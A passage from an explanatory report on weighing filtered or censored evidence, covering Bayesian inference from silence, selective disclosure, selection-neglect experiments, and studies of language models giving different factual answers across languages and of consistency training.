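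A corpus that ends in 1930 can be one-sided in this way because it contains forecasts but not the events that disproved them. Landymore reports that Talkie generated an answer calling talking pictures "overrated" and predicting that they would never replace silent films. The answer probably reflected opinions from the period. This is a single answer, and nobody measured the model's confidence in it, but its wording contains no doubt.

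The multilingual studies do not test one-sided coverage directly, because the researchers did not choose questions on which one party had written most of the text. In a language such as Turkmen, coverage may be both thin and one-sided. A corpus might contain only a dozen articles about a minister, all from the state press. The small number of articles should lower a model's confidence and their agreement should raise it, but these studies do not show which effect is stronger.

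## How should a reasoner weigh evidence it knows to be filtered?

Suppose a dozen articles in the state press praise a minister. Their value as evidence that he has done well depends on what the editors would have printed if he had done badly. If the editors would have printed criticism, its absence is good evidence in his favour, but if they would have printed the same praise anyway, the articles are almost worthless as evidence, even if every sentence in them is true.

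A reader should consider that a report reached them, as well as its content. To do this, the reader compares the probability of receiving exactly these reports if a claim is true with the probability of receiving them if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of the claim by the first probability divided by the second, so the odds stay the same if the two are equal. The calculation also works when no report arrives.

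### Silence about a protest

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a protest took place in a distant city last week. Newspapers never invent protests, and none reported one that week. At a 30% rate, 300 of 1,000 such weeks would have a protest.

A free press that reports 90% of protests would cover 270 and miss 30. Newspapers would be silent in 730 weeks: the 30 with an unreported protest and the 700 in which nothing happened. The chance that a silent week had a protest is 30 ÷ 730, or about 4%. A censored press that reports only 5% of protests would miss 285, so it would be silent in 985 weeks. The chance is then 285 ÷ 985, or about 29%, and the reader has learned almost nothing. If *p* is the initial probability of a protest and *r* is the share of protests that newspapers report:

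probability of a protest after silence = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

A reader who thinks the two kinds of press are equally likely can combine the two sets of weeks. There are 315 protests in 1,715 silent weeks, or about 18%. This is slightly above the midpoint of the two estimates because silence is more common under censorship. Silence also raises the probability that the press is censored from 50% to 57%.

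### "I would have heard about it by now"

Philosophers classify many inferences from absence as fallacies, but *The epistemology of absence-based inference* notes exceptions. The title of Sanford Goldberg's chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) is one of them. Goldberg calls the condition that makes this inference reliable "coverage". Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, explains that coverage requires some group to reliably discover and quickly report facts of the relevant kind, and their reports to reach the person making the inference.

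A single reporting rate can combine several steps. A journalist has to learn of the protest, an editor has to print the story and the reader has to see it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the reader hears about only 73% of protests, and silence lowers the estimate to 10% instead of the 4% it would reach if the overall rate were 90%.

Writing in the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, because he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had received little news coverage. By contrast, someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume that it is standing. Goldberg adds that many people still expect the local coverage they had before many local papers closed. Thin coverage can therefore make silence misleading even without censorship.

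Levy points out that coverage also depends on how detailed a claim is. Most people would hear about a major reversal in climate science, but they might not hear about a small revision to one estimate. He argues that coverage can survive some censorship. Even if social media platforms ban certain objections to a scientific claim, the public can still rely on experts who have considered those objections, provided that the experts would change their minds if the objections were good and that news of the change would spread. This defence requires an informed group whose conclusions the censor doesn't block, but after a protest in a censored city, the censor may be silencing the people who know what happened.

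Levy also accepts that people may be unable to tell whether their coverage is good or bad. Either way, they believe they would have heard. As with the newspaper reports on bridges, they need a different kind of evidence to learn the reporting rate.

### Reports chosen by an advocate

A speaker can mislead without lying by choosing which facts to report. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The table shows three possibilities.

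| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported any result | 89% |
| Reports three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so three heads on flips picked in advance raise them to 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and each of those halves the odds. Under the middle rule, the report is weak evidence because both coins often produce at least three heads: the coin that favours heads does so 99.7% of the time and the other 70%.

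The praise for the minister resembles the middle rule. Suppose the state press would praise him unanimously with probability 1 if he deserved it and 0.95 if he did not. A reader who began at 50% should move to only 51%. If a free press would praise him unanimously 40% of the time when he deserved it and 2% when he did not, the reader should move to 95%. Extra articles in the state press add no evidence if the same government order produced them all.

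Criticism would be far more informative than praise. In this example, every state newspaper praises the minister when he deserves it, so one critical article would show that he does not. Real newspapers are less predictable, but criticism is still strong evidence when editors have strong reasons to suppress it.

### When silence reveals bad news

The protest example treats the reporting rate as fixed. But a party with an interest in the reader's opinion can anticipate how the reader will interpret silence and decide what to disclose accordingly. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses this with a salesman who has data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He may withhold data but cannot misreport them.

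Suppose a ministry has graded a bridge from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The ministry wants the public to think well of the bridge. It can publish or hide the certificate that shows the grade, but it cannot forge one.

1. If the ministry never published certificates, people would assume the average grade, 3. It would therefore gain by publishing a 4 or a 5.
2. People would then take silence to mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. The ministry would now gain by publishing a 3.
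3. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so the ministry would publish a 2 as well.
4. Only a grade of 1 is left, and silence now gives it away.

Milgrom proved that in his model a salesman always discloses everything relevant to the purchase, as long as the buyer acts in their own interest and takes the salesman's motives into account. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so he gains nothing by withholding it. Economists call this unravelling.

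The result depends on strong conditions: the salesman cannot lie, communication costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling can fail when the audience does not know how much the speaker knows. If there is a 50% chance that the ministry never inspected the bridge, it may be silent because it has no grade to report. The ministry can then hide a grade of 1 or 2, and people who take this into account should estimate the grade at about 2.6. That is below the average of 3, so silence is still bad news, but it no longer implies the worst grade.

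Limited attention also prevents full disclosure. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable items. The buyer should therefore assume that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. If the ministry publicises the ten best of its 100 bridges, and the lowest grade among them is 4, the other 90 probably have grades of 4 or lower.

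Withholding information is occasionally a sign of quality. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research which found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene scores, while somewhat lower-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from worse competitors. A reader who assumed the worst about every restaurant that withheld its score would misjudge the best ones.

These conditions matter when a reader interprets gaps in censored news. If a ministry has a bridge's inspection results and could publish them freely, its refusal is evidence that the bridge is unsound. A newspaper that fears punishment might stay silent whether or not the bridge is sound, so its silence is much weaker evidence. A corpus may lack both the ministry's results and the newspaper's investigation, but a reader should not draw the same inference from the two gaps.

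### How people handle hidden evidence

People are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for a filter when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only when there were fewer than three. Participants had to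 correctly answer questions about this rule before starting.

After a guess above 100, any hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, so its expected value was 70. In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The correct method adds two hidden numbers at 70 each:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

The 74 participants in this version gave a median estimate of 120. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one. They had no more information than the others, but their median estimate was 110.

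Enke scored each estimate from eight rounds on a scale from 0, the correct answer, to 1, a plain average of the visible numbers. The mean was 0.49. In three versions of the experiment, about half of the participants followed a reasonably consistent rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. The mean therefore did not come from most people making half the necessary correction.

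Difficulty with the arithmetic seems to explain only part of the error. When Enke asked directly for the expected average of numbers above or below 100, almost 80% of participants got it right. Three further tests suggest that the hidden numbers often did not come to mind:

- A hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers reduced the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30.
- People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, although the hidden ones were no harder to work out.
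- Many people ignored hidden numbers even when the computer had chosen them at random, so the error is not limited to biased selection.

Feedback on six practice rounds did not help. Jin and colleagues' result suggests that longer experience might help, although their game was different. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence that people neglect selection, in a game where investors learned from other people's outcomes.

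Enke's participants knew the rule and could count the hidden numbers. Newspaper readers usually know neither the editors' rule nor how many stories are missing, so they may do worse. The base model that gives every bridge a 91% chance of having passed makes much the same error as the participants who averaged only the visible numbers. But Enke studied people, so the hint's success is not evidence that a similar prompt would correct a model.

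### Discounting without believing the opposite

Under Bayes' rule, praise from the state press should lower a reader's estimate that a minister has done well only if such praise is more likely when he has done badly. Praise from the censored press raised the estimate from 50% to 51%, so it was still weak evidence in his favour. If a government instead launched campaigns of praise for 60% of failing ministers and 30% of successful ones, a campaign should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. A reader needs evidence of such a pattern before believing the opposite of what the press prints, and general distrust is not enough.

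Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay debated a harder version of this problem. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and a "clever arguer" who may omit facts but cannot lie argues that it is in a particular box. Tom Breton suggested that the listener should lower their estimate for that box as soon as the arguer begins, to compensate for the coming bias. Yudkowsky replied that the estimate should start at 50%, rise with each point and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener doesn't know until then that there are no more points. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer before he gave any reasons. The listener would have learned almost nothing and should stay near 50%, which is a good argument against lowering the estimate in advance.

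Yudkowsky's answer allows an advocate's case to count against him when better evidence would probably have appeared if it existed. For example, if a government has had years to show that a minister succeeded and has published only vague praise, the absence of better evidence should lower the reader's estimate of the minister's success. The inference depends on what the government could have shown. A third commenter pointed out that a listener who reacted to every weak argument by favouring the other box would also be easy to fool, because that box's owner could pay someone to argue badly for the first one.

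### True statements from biased sources

It may seem unfair to discount a report because a government published it, since the source of a claim does not determine whether it is true. Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. If boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have a blue stamp, the stamp is still evidence of a diamond when a salesman points it out.

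The discount for filtering applies to what a reader can infer from a report, so it matters much less once the reader can check the claim directly. An engineer who has inspected a bridge has little need to know who first called it unsafe. Most readers can't inspect the bridge, so for them, what the publisher tends to print or leave out is part of the evidence.

Those habits can also make a report stronger evidence. Suppose a state agency reports a bridge collapse abroad in 90% of the cases where one has happened and in 30% of those where none has. Its report multiplies the odds of a collapse by three. Suppose it reports a collapse at home in only 10% of the cases where one has happened, but in just 0.1% of those where none has. That admission multiplies the odds by 100. The appropriate discount therefore depends on the claim as well as the outlet, and a reader who gave everything from the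 agency the same low weight would discard some of the best evidence available.

How much weight to give filtered evidence also depends on what the reader already knows. Yudkowsky argues that people who know a dispute well have probably heard the best arguments for their own side, so when they meet an argument against it, they have no reason to assume that evidence they haven't seen will answer it. Someone who is new to the dispute and has heard only one side should be much more cautious. Hearing an opposing advocate can help, because each side has a motive to present what the other leaves out. Yudkowsky considers hearing two advocates almost as good as having one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but less reliable for questions with many sides.

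### Disagreement about the filter

All these calculations need an estimate of how the filter works, and people often disagree about that. Even State Media Monitor's specialists changed their classification of the US Agency for Global Media in 2025. A reader could choose whichever reporting rate supports the conclusion they already prefer.

Suppose two readers each think there is a 30% chance of a protest, and then the newspapers don't report one. One reader is 90% sure that the press is free, so her estimate falls to 7%. The other is 90% sure that it is censored, so his falls only to 27%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about the press, though they may not realize it.

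Readers can test their views of the press on an event they know about from another source. Suppose foreign diplomats saw a protest in the same city last year that no newspaper reported. A censored press would fail to report such a protest 95% of the time, and a free press 10% of the time. A reader who had thought a censored press and a free one equally likely should now be about 90% sure that the press is censored, and should raise their estimate of the chance of the new protest from 18% to 27%. This assumes that editors would treat the two protests alike, but they might report a strike over wages and not a march against the president. Readers who have no such test and cannot agree on how likely censorship is can at least report that the chance of the new protest is between 4% and 29%.

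An audience's uncertainty about the filter can also hurt a speaker who would prefer to be open. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run others and reveal only some of the results. If the sender would gain by hiding results and the audience is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced experiment. A newspaper that lets outsiders check which stories it rejects may therefore be more persuasive.

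If the press never reported protests, its silence would leave the reader's estimate at 30%, because it would be just as silent in weeks when nothing happened. Silence is therefore not proof that the protest happened, even if the reader suspects a cover-up. The estimate should rise only if the reader observes something that is more common when there is a protest. Suppose the authorities cut off the city's mobile internet in 40% of weeks with a protest and 2% of other weeks. News of a shutdown would raise the estimate from 30% to 90%, even if no newspaper ever mentioned the protest.

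## What does it show when a model answers differently in different languages?

A user can check a multilingual model's answers in one language against its answers in another. The second language may draw on text that the first language's censors did not control, because a government that controls what people write in one language seldom controls what they write in every other. If a model gives one date for a massacre in Chinese and another in English, at least one of the dates is wrong, and a user can tell this without knowing the correct date.

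Cross-lingual factual inconsistency occurs when a model answers the same factual question differently in different languages. It differs from political slant that varies with the language of the prompt, since a slanted answer can still be true. Censorship can cause inconsistency, but so can ordinary weaknesses in a language or a word whose meaning changes in translation.

### Measuring disagreement

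Researchers measure inconsistency by asking a model the same questions in each language. The simplest score is the share of questions that the model answers the same way in two languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced a finer score, RankC, which compares how a model ranks all the candidate answers in each language. RankC does not depend on whether the top answer is right.

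The models of that time had low consistency, and larger ones were not visibly more consistent. Languages that shared more vocabulary were more consistent with each other. When the researchers edited a new fact into a model in one language, the fact was more likely to carry over to languages that were already consistent with the first. They suggested that facts pass between languages mainly through shared words rather than a deeper representation common to all languages.

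Comparing one answer per language can mislead, because a model that gives two answers roughly equal probability may produce either. Researchers can ask the question many times in each language and use each answer's frequency as an estimate of its probability. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares the two sets of frequencies. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when the languages have no answer in common.

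Suppose we ask a model ten times in English and ten times in Bulgarian to name the country of the chess champion Boris Spassky, who was a Soviet citizen and later also a French one.

| | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bulgarian | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If *p* and *q* are an answer's frequencies in the two languages and *m* is their average:

distance = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *m*))

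The English sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = 0.13, and the Bulgarian sum is 0.12. Half their total is about 0.125, and the square root of that gives a distance of 0.35. The distance can also reveal a shift when the most common answer is the same in both languages. For example, if the model names two countries with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 in one language and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, the distance is 0.30.

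Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, used this measure on four open models in six languages, with ten answers per question at each of two levels of randomness. The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. The average was 0.13 for questions about capitals and 0.41 for those about people's occupations.

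Some of this distance is chance. A model evenly split between two answers in both languages could easily give a six-four split in one language and a four-six split in the other, a distance of 0.17. Manev considers the pattern systematic because it was similar at both levels of randomness. Many of the questions also have several right answers, as with Spassky, so a large distance does not always mean an error.

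The difference between languages also depends on the kind of question. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made four false versions of each by swapping one of the names. They had five models judge all 2,500 statements in each of eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German, so a test with only true statements would have shown no problem. But when a related name replaced the right answer, the model rejected 58% of the false statements in German and only 30% in Korean.

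In Korean, this model mostly answered "true" whatever the statement. Two Qwen3 models tended to answer "false" instead, rejecting most false statements in Korean but accepting no more than 40% of the true ones. Such tendencies can make a model's answers agree or disagree across languages even when it has learned the same facts in each. In 59 of 80 comparisons, models rejected plausible falsehoods at least as often as absurd ones, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on how familiar a statement looks.

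### Facts the model cannot reach

A model may have learned a fact in English and still fail to produce it in Japanese. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such failures begin with names. They tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, asking each model for the facts and for translations of the two names in each one, such as "France" and "Paris". For each pair of languages, they measured consistency by dividing the number of facts a model got right in both by the number it got right in at least one.

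Across the 136 pairs of languages, models answered more consistently when they were better at translating the subject's name, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model. They rarely recalled a fact in both languages if they could translate neither name. Putting the subject's English name into the question raised both accuracy and consistency, especially in models trained mainly on English. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because models do everything better in some languages. The name "France" does not reveal the capital, so the models must already have learned many of the facts they had failed to give.

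von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, found similar failures inside a model. They built a set of almost 60,000 Wikidata facts, each with matched multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, and studied two models with 7 billion parameters: OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5. In some of OLMo's failures, the later layers ranked the right answer highly in English but not in the language of the question. In a Spanish example, the model had retrieved "London" but did not produce "Londres". When OLMo had to write its own answers, however, its most common failure was an incoherent reply, such as a random number or a mixture of languages.

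Manev looked for hidden answers in the other direction, by trying to make Gemma 3 12B, prompted in English, answer as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. There were three main methods:

- a persona prompt that told the model to answer as a typical person from the country would;
- steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards the other language's preferred answers;
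- further training on pairs of answers, one favoured in each language.

All three methods usually worked. On one set of test facts, the distance between the model's English and Bulgarian answers fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with the persona prompt and to 0.50 with each of the others. The persona prompt involved no training, so the model could already produce those answers in English. Manev concludes that models are inconsistent at least partly because the language of the prompt determines which of several learned answers they give.

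In one setting, steering towards Bulgarian also worsened the answers on 182 ordinary facts and improved them on only 36. The persona prompt did less damage, but it changed much more than factual answers. On questions about customs, such as when people eat dinner, it raised the share of local answers from 33% to 86%, while steering left it at 33%. A prompt that asks for a typical Bulgarian's view may be just as likely to produce a false local belief as a true one.

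### Languages with different evidence

Answers can also differ because people who write in different languages make different claims. Territorial disputes are a clear case, since each side's press and schoolbooks usually support its own claim. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of 726 questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks, in English and in the claimants' languages, which claimant a territory belongs to.

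For 161 of the territories, one country is clearly in control. The table shows how often GPT-4 named that country, with and without an instruction to take a particular point of view.

| Point of view | Asked in the controlling country's language | Asked in a rival claimant's language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 63.2% |
| United Nations peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% |
| Citizen of the country whose language it is | 80.6% | 60.3% |

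When asked in Russian which country Crimea belongs to, GPT-4 chose Russia but noted that other countries recognise the peninsula as Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. For the Golan Heights, it chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. When told to consider religion and language first, it still chose Israel in Hebrew, citing Judaism and the Hebrew language, but chose Syria in Arabic, citing Islam and the Arabic language.

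These answers suggest that GPT-4 had learned both sides' claims and that the language of the prompt affected which one it put first. The researchers did not search the training text, so they could not show that it caused the imbalance. The model might instead have inferred the user's nationality from the language and given the answer that user would prefer. The peacekeeper prompt halved the gap, which fits either explanation.

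A later study of East Asian disputes, *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), compared the influence of the prompt's language with that of the model's national origin. The prompt's language had more influence on answers to factual questions, though these generally stayed correct. The model's origin mattered more on disputable questions, especially for Korean and Chinese models. Comparing one model's answers across languages would miss a slant that appears in every language.

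Retrieval may reduce the differences. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), GPT-4o set out the arguments in the retrieved documents before answering BorderLines questions. This raised its two agreement scores by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary retrieval. Both scores count an answer as a success only if it names the country in control, so a model that always favoured the occupying power would score very well.

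### Words that differ in meaning

Sometimes both answers are right because the question's meaning changes in translation. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, discuss the English phrase "know how" and its usual Japanese equivalent. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, people read about someone who had studied skiing from books and videos but had never skied. 68% of Japanese speakers judged that this person knew how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. When the story was about someone who had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without practice, 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers judged that the person knew how.

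Everyone read the same facts, and the difference reversed between the stories, so neither group was simply more generous. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that the two phrases express different concepts. When they gave the stories to commercial chatbots, the answers differed between English and Japanese and between chatbots. A developer has to choose between giving the same answer in every language and following each language's normal usage, and more training text would not settle that choice.

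### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when an evaluator changes the question.

| Cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach a fact it has learned | Have it translate the names, then add the English name to the question | It mistranslates the name, and the added name corrects the answer |
| The languages carry different evidence | Ask many times in each language, then search the corpus | Each language has its own steady answer, and the text in that language supports it |
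| The words differ in meaning | Replace the word with a plain description, and survey native speakers | The model's answers converge, and speakers disagree about the original word |

No single test can show why a model's answers differ between languages. Suppose a model answers in Turkmen that a dam opened on time and in English that it opened two years late. Adding the dam's English name to the Turkmen question might change the answer because it leads the model to draw on English reports, even if the model already recognized the Turkmen name. Repeated sampling also helps, because steady answers in Turkmen would suggest that the model had learned a different account.

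The wording of a question also needs testing. In BorderLines, "a territory of" can mean that a country governs a place or has a legal right to it. An evaluator could ask separately who governs Crimea and which country most governments recognise as its owner. If GPT-4's Russian and Ukrainian answers matched on both questions, the original disagreement would have been about the word "territory".

### Disagreement as a warning

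Disagreement between languages might warn a user that an answer is unreliable, even when nobody knows the cause. On exam questions, the non-English answer is usually the worse one. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) examined a model that grades other models' answers. When its judgment in another language differed from its English one, the English one was usually correct. The most common change was to accept a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. English answers may not be better on a subject where the English text is the one-sided part of the corpus.

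Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, built a system that abstains when a model's answers in several languages do not match. For each question, it does the following:

1. Translate the question and its answer options into a group of other languages, usually six.
2. Have the model answer in each language, and translate the answers back.
3. Select the answer most similar to all the others.
4. Compute a confidence from that similarity, giving extra weight to near matches, and abstain if it is below a cutoff.

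Duwal tested five models on 200 exam questions in each of six languages. The table gives the best result in each language.

| Language of the question | Best accuracy without MKA | Best score with MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. MKA's score adds the share of questions answered correctly to the share where abstaining avoided a wrong answer, then multiplies the total by the share answered. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right, and MKA makes it abstain on 40 of the other 75. The score is 0.65 × 0.60 = 39%, although the user still gets only 25 right answers. The abstentions help someone who would be harmed by a wrong answer, but they don't add to the model's knowledge. Duwal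 also chose each model's cutoff from the same runs that produced the scores, which probably inflated the scores.

The losses in Yoruba may come from the translation program, which handles that language much worse than it does Swahili. Bad translations create disagreement that has nothing to do with the model's knowledge. MKA may therefore be least reliable for languages with little text, where users most need a warning.

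Agreement across languages is harder to interpret than disagreement, because the answers may all rest on one source. If the restaurant from the earlier example had its brochure translated into six languages, a model could give the false opening date of 1890 in all six, and MKA would assign that answer high confidence. News agencies and governments also publish the same text in many languages. Even without translated text, a model may answer in 17 languages from what it learned in English, since several studies have found that models process other languages through English-like internal representations.

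A model's answers can also agree across languages because it uses a shortcut. In an early version of the PolyFact questions, a program could score 70% without reading the question, by picking whichever option was most often the right answer elsewhere. Random guessing would score 25%. The shortcut works equally well in every language, so a model that used it would have looked both knowledgeable and consistent. von Rad and colleagues replaced the wrong options, which lowered the shortcut's score to 29%.

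The answer with the most support across languages is also an unreliable guide. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains a model towards that answer. It was right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

### What happens when training forces agreement

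Developers can train a model to answer consistently, but doing so might spread the errors of the dominant language while removing the disagreement that would have revealed them. The mathematics of one leading method shows how this could happen. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced direct consistency optimization (DCO), which needs no answer key. For each answer, it combines the original model's probabilities in two languages, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

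new probability in language A ∝ (old probability in A) × (old probability in B)^β

The setting β controls how strongly language B influences language A, and each language has its own β. Suppose the model gives the false date 1890 a probability of 0.9 in English, where the guidebooks repeat it, and 0.3 in the language of the local archive, where 1923 gets 0.7. With β = 1 for both languages, multiplying the two languages' probabilities gives 0.27 for 1890 and 0.07 for 1923. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, 1890 has a probability of 0.79 in both languages, because the model was more confident in English.

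Developers can also protect a language with plentiful text by giving it a small β and the other language a large one. With β set to ½ for English and 2 for the archive's language, the false date gets 85% in English and 97% in the archive's language. If the false date had been in the archive's language instead, the same setting would have helped to correct it.

The formula also treats agreement as extra evidence. If both languages start at 90% for the false date, 1890, because their text comes from the same brochure, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, and the target for that date rises to 99%. These figures are the ideal result of training, which a real model may not reach.

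PolyFact allows a partial test of the worry, because von Rad and colleagues report how often a model's answers agreed across all 12 languages and were right, and how often they agreed and were wrong. They compared DCO with three other methods:

- **Supervised training** teaches the right answer in each language separately.
- **CM-Align** uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for the other languages.
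- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning, gives a point for each right answer, deducts half a point for a reply that is not among the options, and adds a bonus if all 12 languages are right.

| Training | OLMo: all right | OLMo: all wrong | Qwen: all right | Qwen: all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Supervised | 1.8% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| CM-Align | 4.3% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
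| GRPO | 1.9% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| DCO | 6.4% | 4.1% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

DCO produced the most agreement across languages, on both right and wrong answers. Consistent errors nearly tripled in OLMo and rose by about three-quarters in Qwen. Consistent right answers rose even more, so the share of unanimous answers that were wrong fell from 47% to 39% in OLMo and from 24% to 20% in Qwen. Agreement became a somewhat better sign that an answer was right, but comparing languages would miss more errors. Supervised training and GRPO, which both use an answer key, did not increase consistent errors in either model.

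The methods ranked differently when the models had to write their own answers. DCO hardly changed Qwen's accuracy, while GRPO raised it by 9.4 percentage points in languages included in the training and by 8.2 in others. For OLMo, CM-Align did best, with gains of 11.8 and 8.9 points in the same two groups, probably because English is a good guide for a model trained mostly on English. Most of GRPO's gain in OLMo came from fewer incoherent answers, so it is only weak evidence that facts transferred between languages.

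These results do not show whether the shared errors came from English. GRPO did increase the number of OLMo's internal units that respond mainly to English, from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Bengali fell from 424 to 271. This may mean that OLMo came to rely more on English, but the researchers did not test what the units do.

On ordinary questions, making a model's answers agree across languages tends to spread correct answers more than errors. In experiments by Liu, Qi and colleagues, DCO without an answer key raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on non-English exam questions from 46% to 53%. Qi, Wang and colleagues found that DCO improved consistency for all three models they tested on all three question sets, usually with higher accuracy. This is probably because when a model fails to recall a fact, its errors differ between languages, while correct answers match. Censorship and propaganda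 can make the errors match too, but questions from general exams and Wikidata rarely test that case.

Agreement between languages can also rise while accuracy falls. When Qi, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to prefer the translated English answer wherever two languages differed, its consistency on exam questions rose by 5.3 points and its accuracy fell by 3.8. In the most extreme case, a method that alters the internal states of Aya, another multilingual model, raised consistency by 26.5 points and lowered accuracy by 27.2, to about chance, because the model gave the same option letter nearly every time.

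Consistency training could also erase differences that should remain. A question about tipping in restaurants should usually be answered differently in Japanese and English. Qi, Wang and colleagues found no general loss on multiple-choice questions about local customs. On open questions, though, DCO sometimes lowered accuracy outside English, by up to 4.3 points. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) objects that medical benchmarks count any answer that differs from the original language's as an error, without showing that the same answer is correct everywhere. One benchmark used Spanish doctors' answers as the key for every language without consulting doctors elsewhere.

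Consistency training seems to affect mainly questions similar to those used in training. DCO training on simple facts barely changed the models' consistency on exam questions, so training on questions about capitals and authors may leave disagreements about censored events largely intact. The risk that a wrong answer replaces a right one is greater if the training questions include contested subjects. To test for this, researchers could train a model on facts it gets wrong in English and right in another language, then count how often it adopts each answer in both languages. Developers can also record the model's answers in every language before training, so that the original disagreements can still serve as a warning.

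## Do models mistake repetition for independent confirmation?

A model's answers in six languages can agree because they all rest on one brochure. Its answers within a single language can also agree because many outlets printed the same text. A government that cannot delete a rival account can still outnumber it by getting many outlets to print the government's own.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a news outlet is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If three outlets investigate separately and all report the claim, each report doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 89%. If two of them only reprint the first, the odds double once and the probability should be 67%. The effective number of sources (how many independent sources would carry as much information) is then one, however many outlets print the story. Real reprints may add slightly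 more, since some editors check a story first. A model that counted ten reprints as ten investigations would raise its confidence to 99.9% without becoming more accurate.

### Copying in ordinary news

Copying is common even where nobody is spreading propaganda. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Their detector splits the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and links articles from different outlets that share enough of them. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so left out many of the matching articles.

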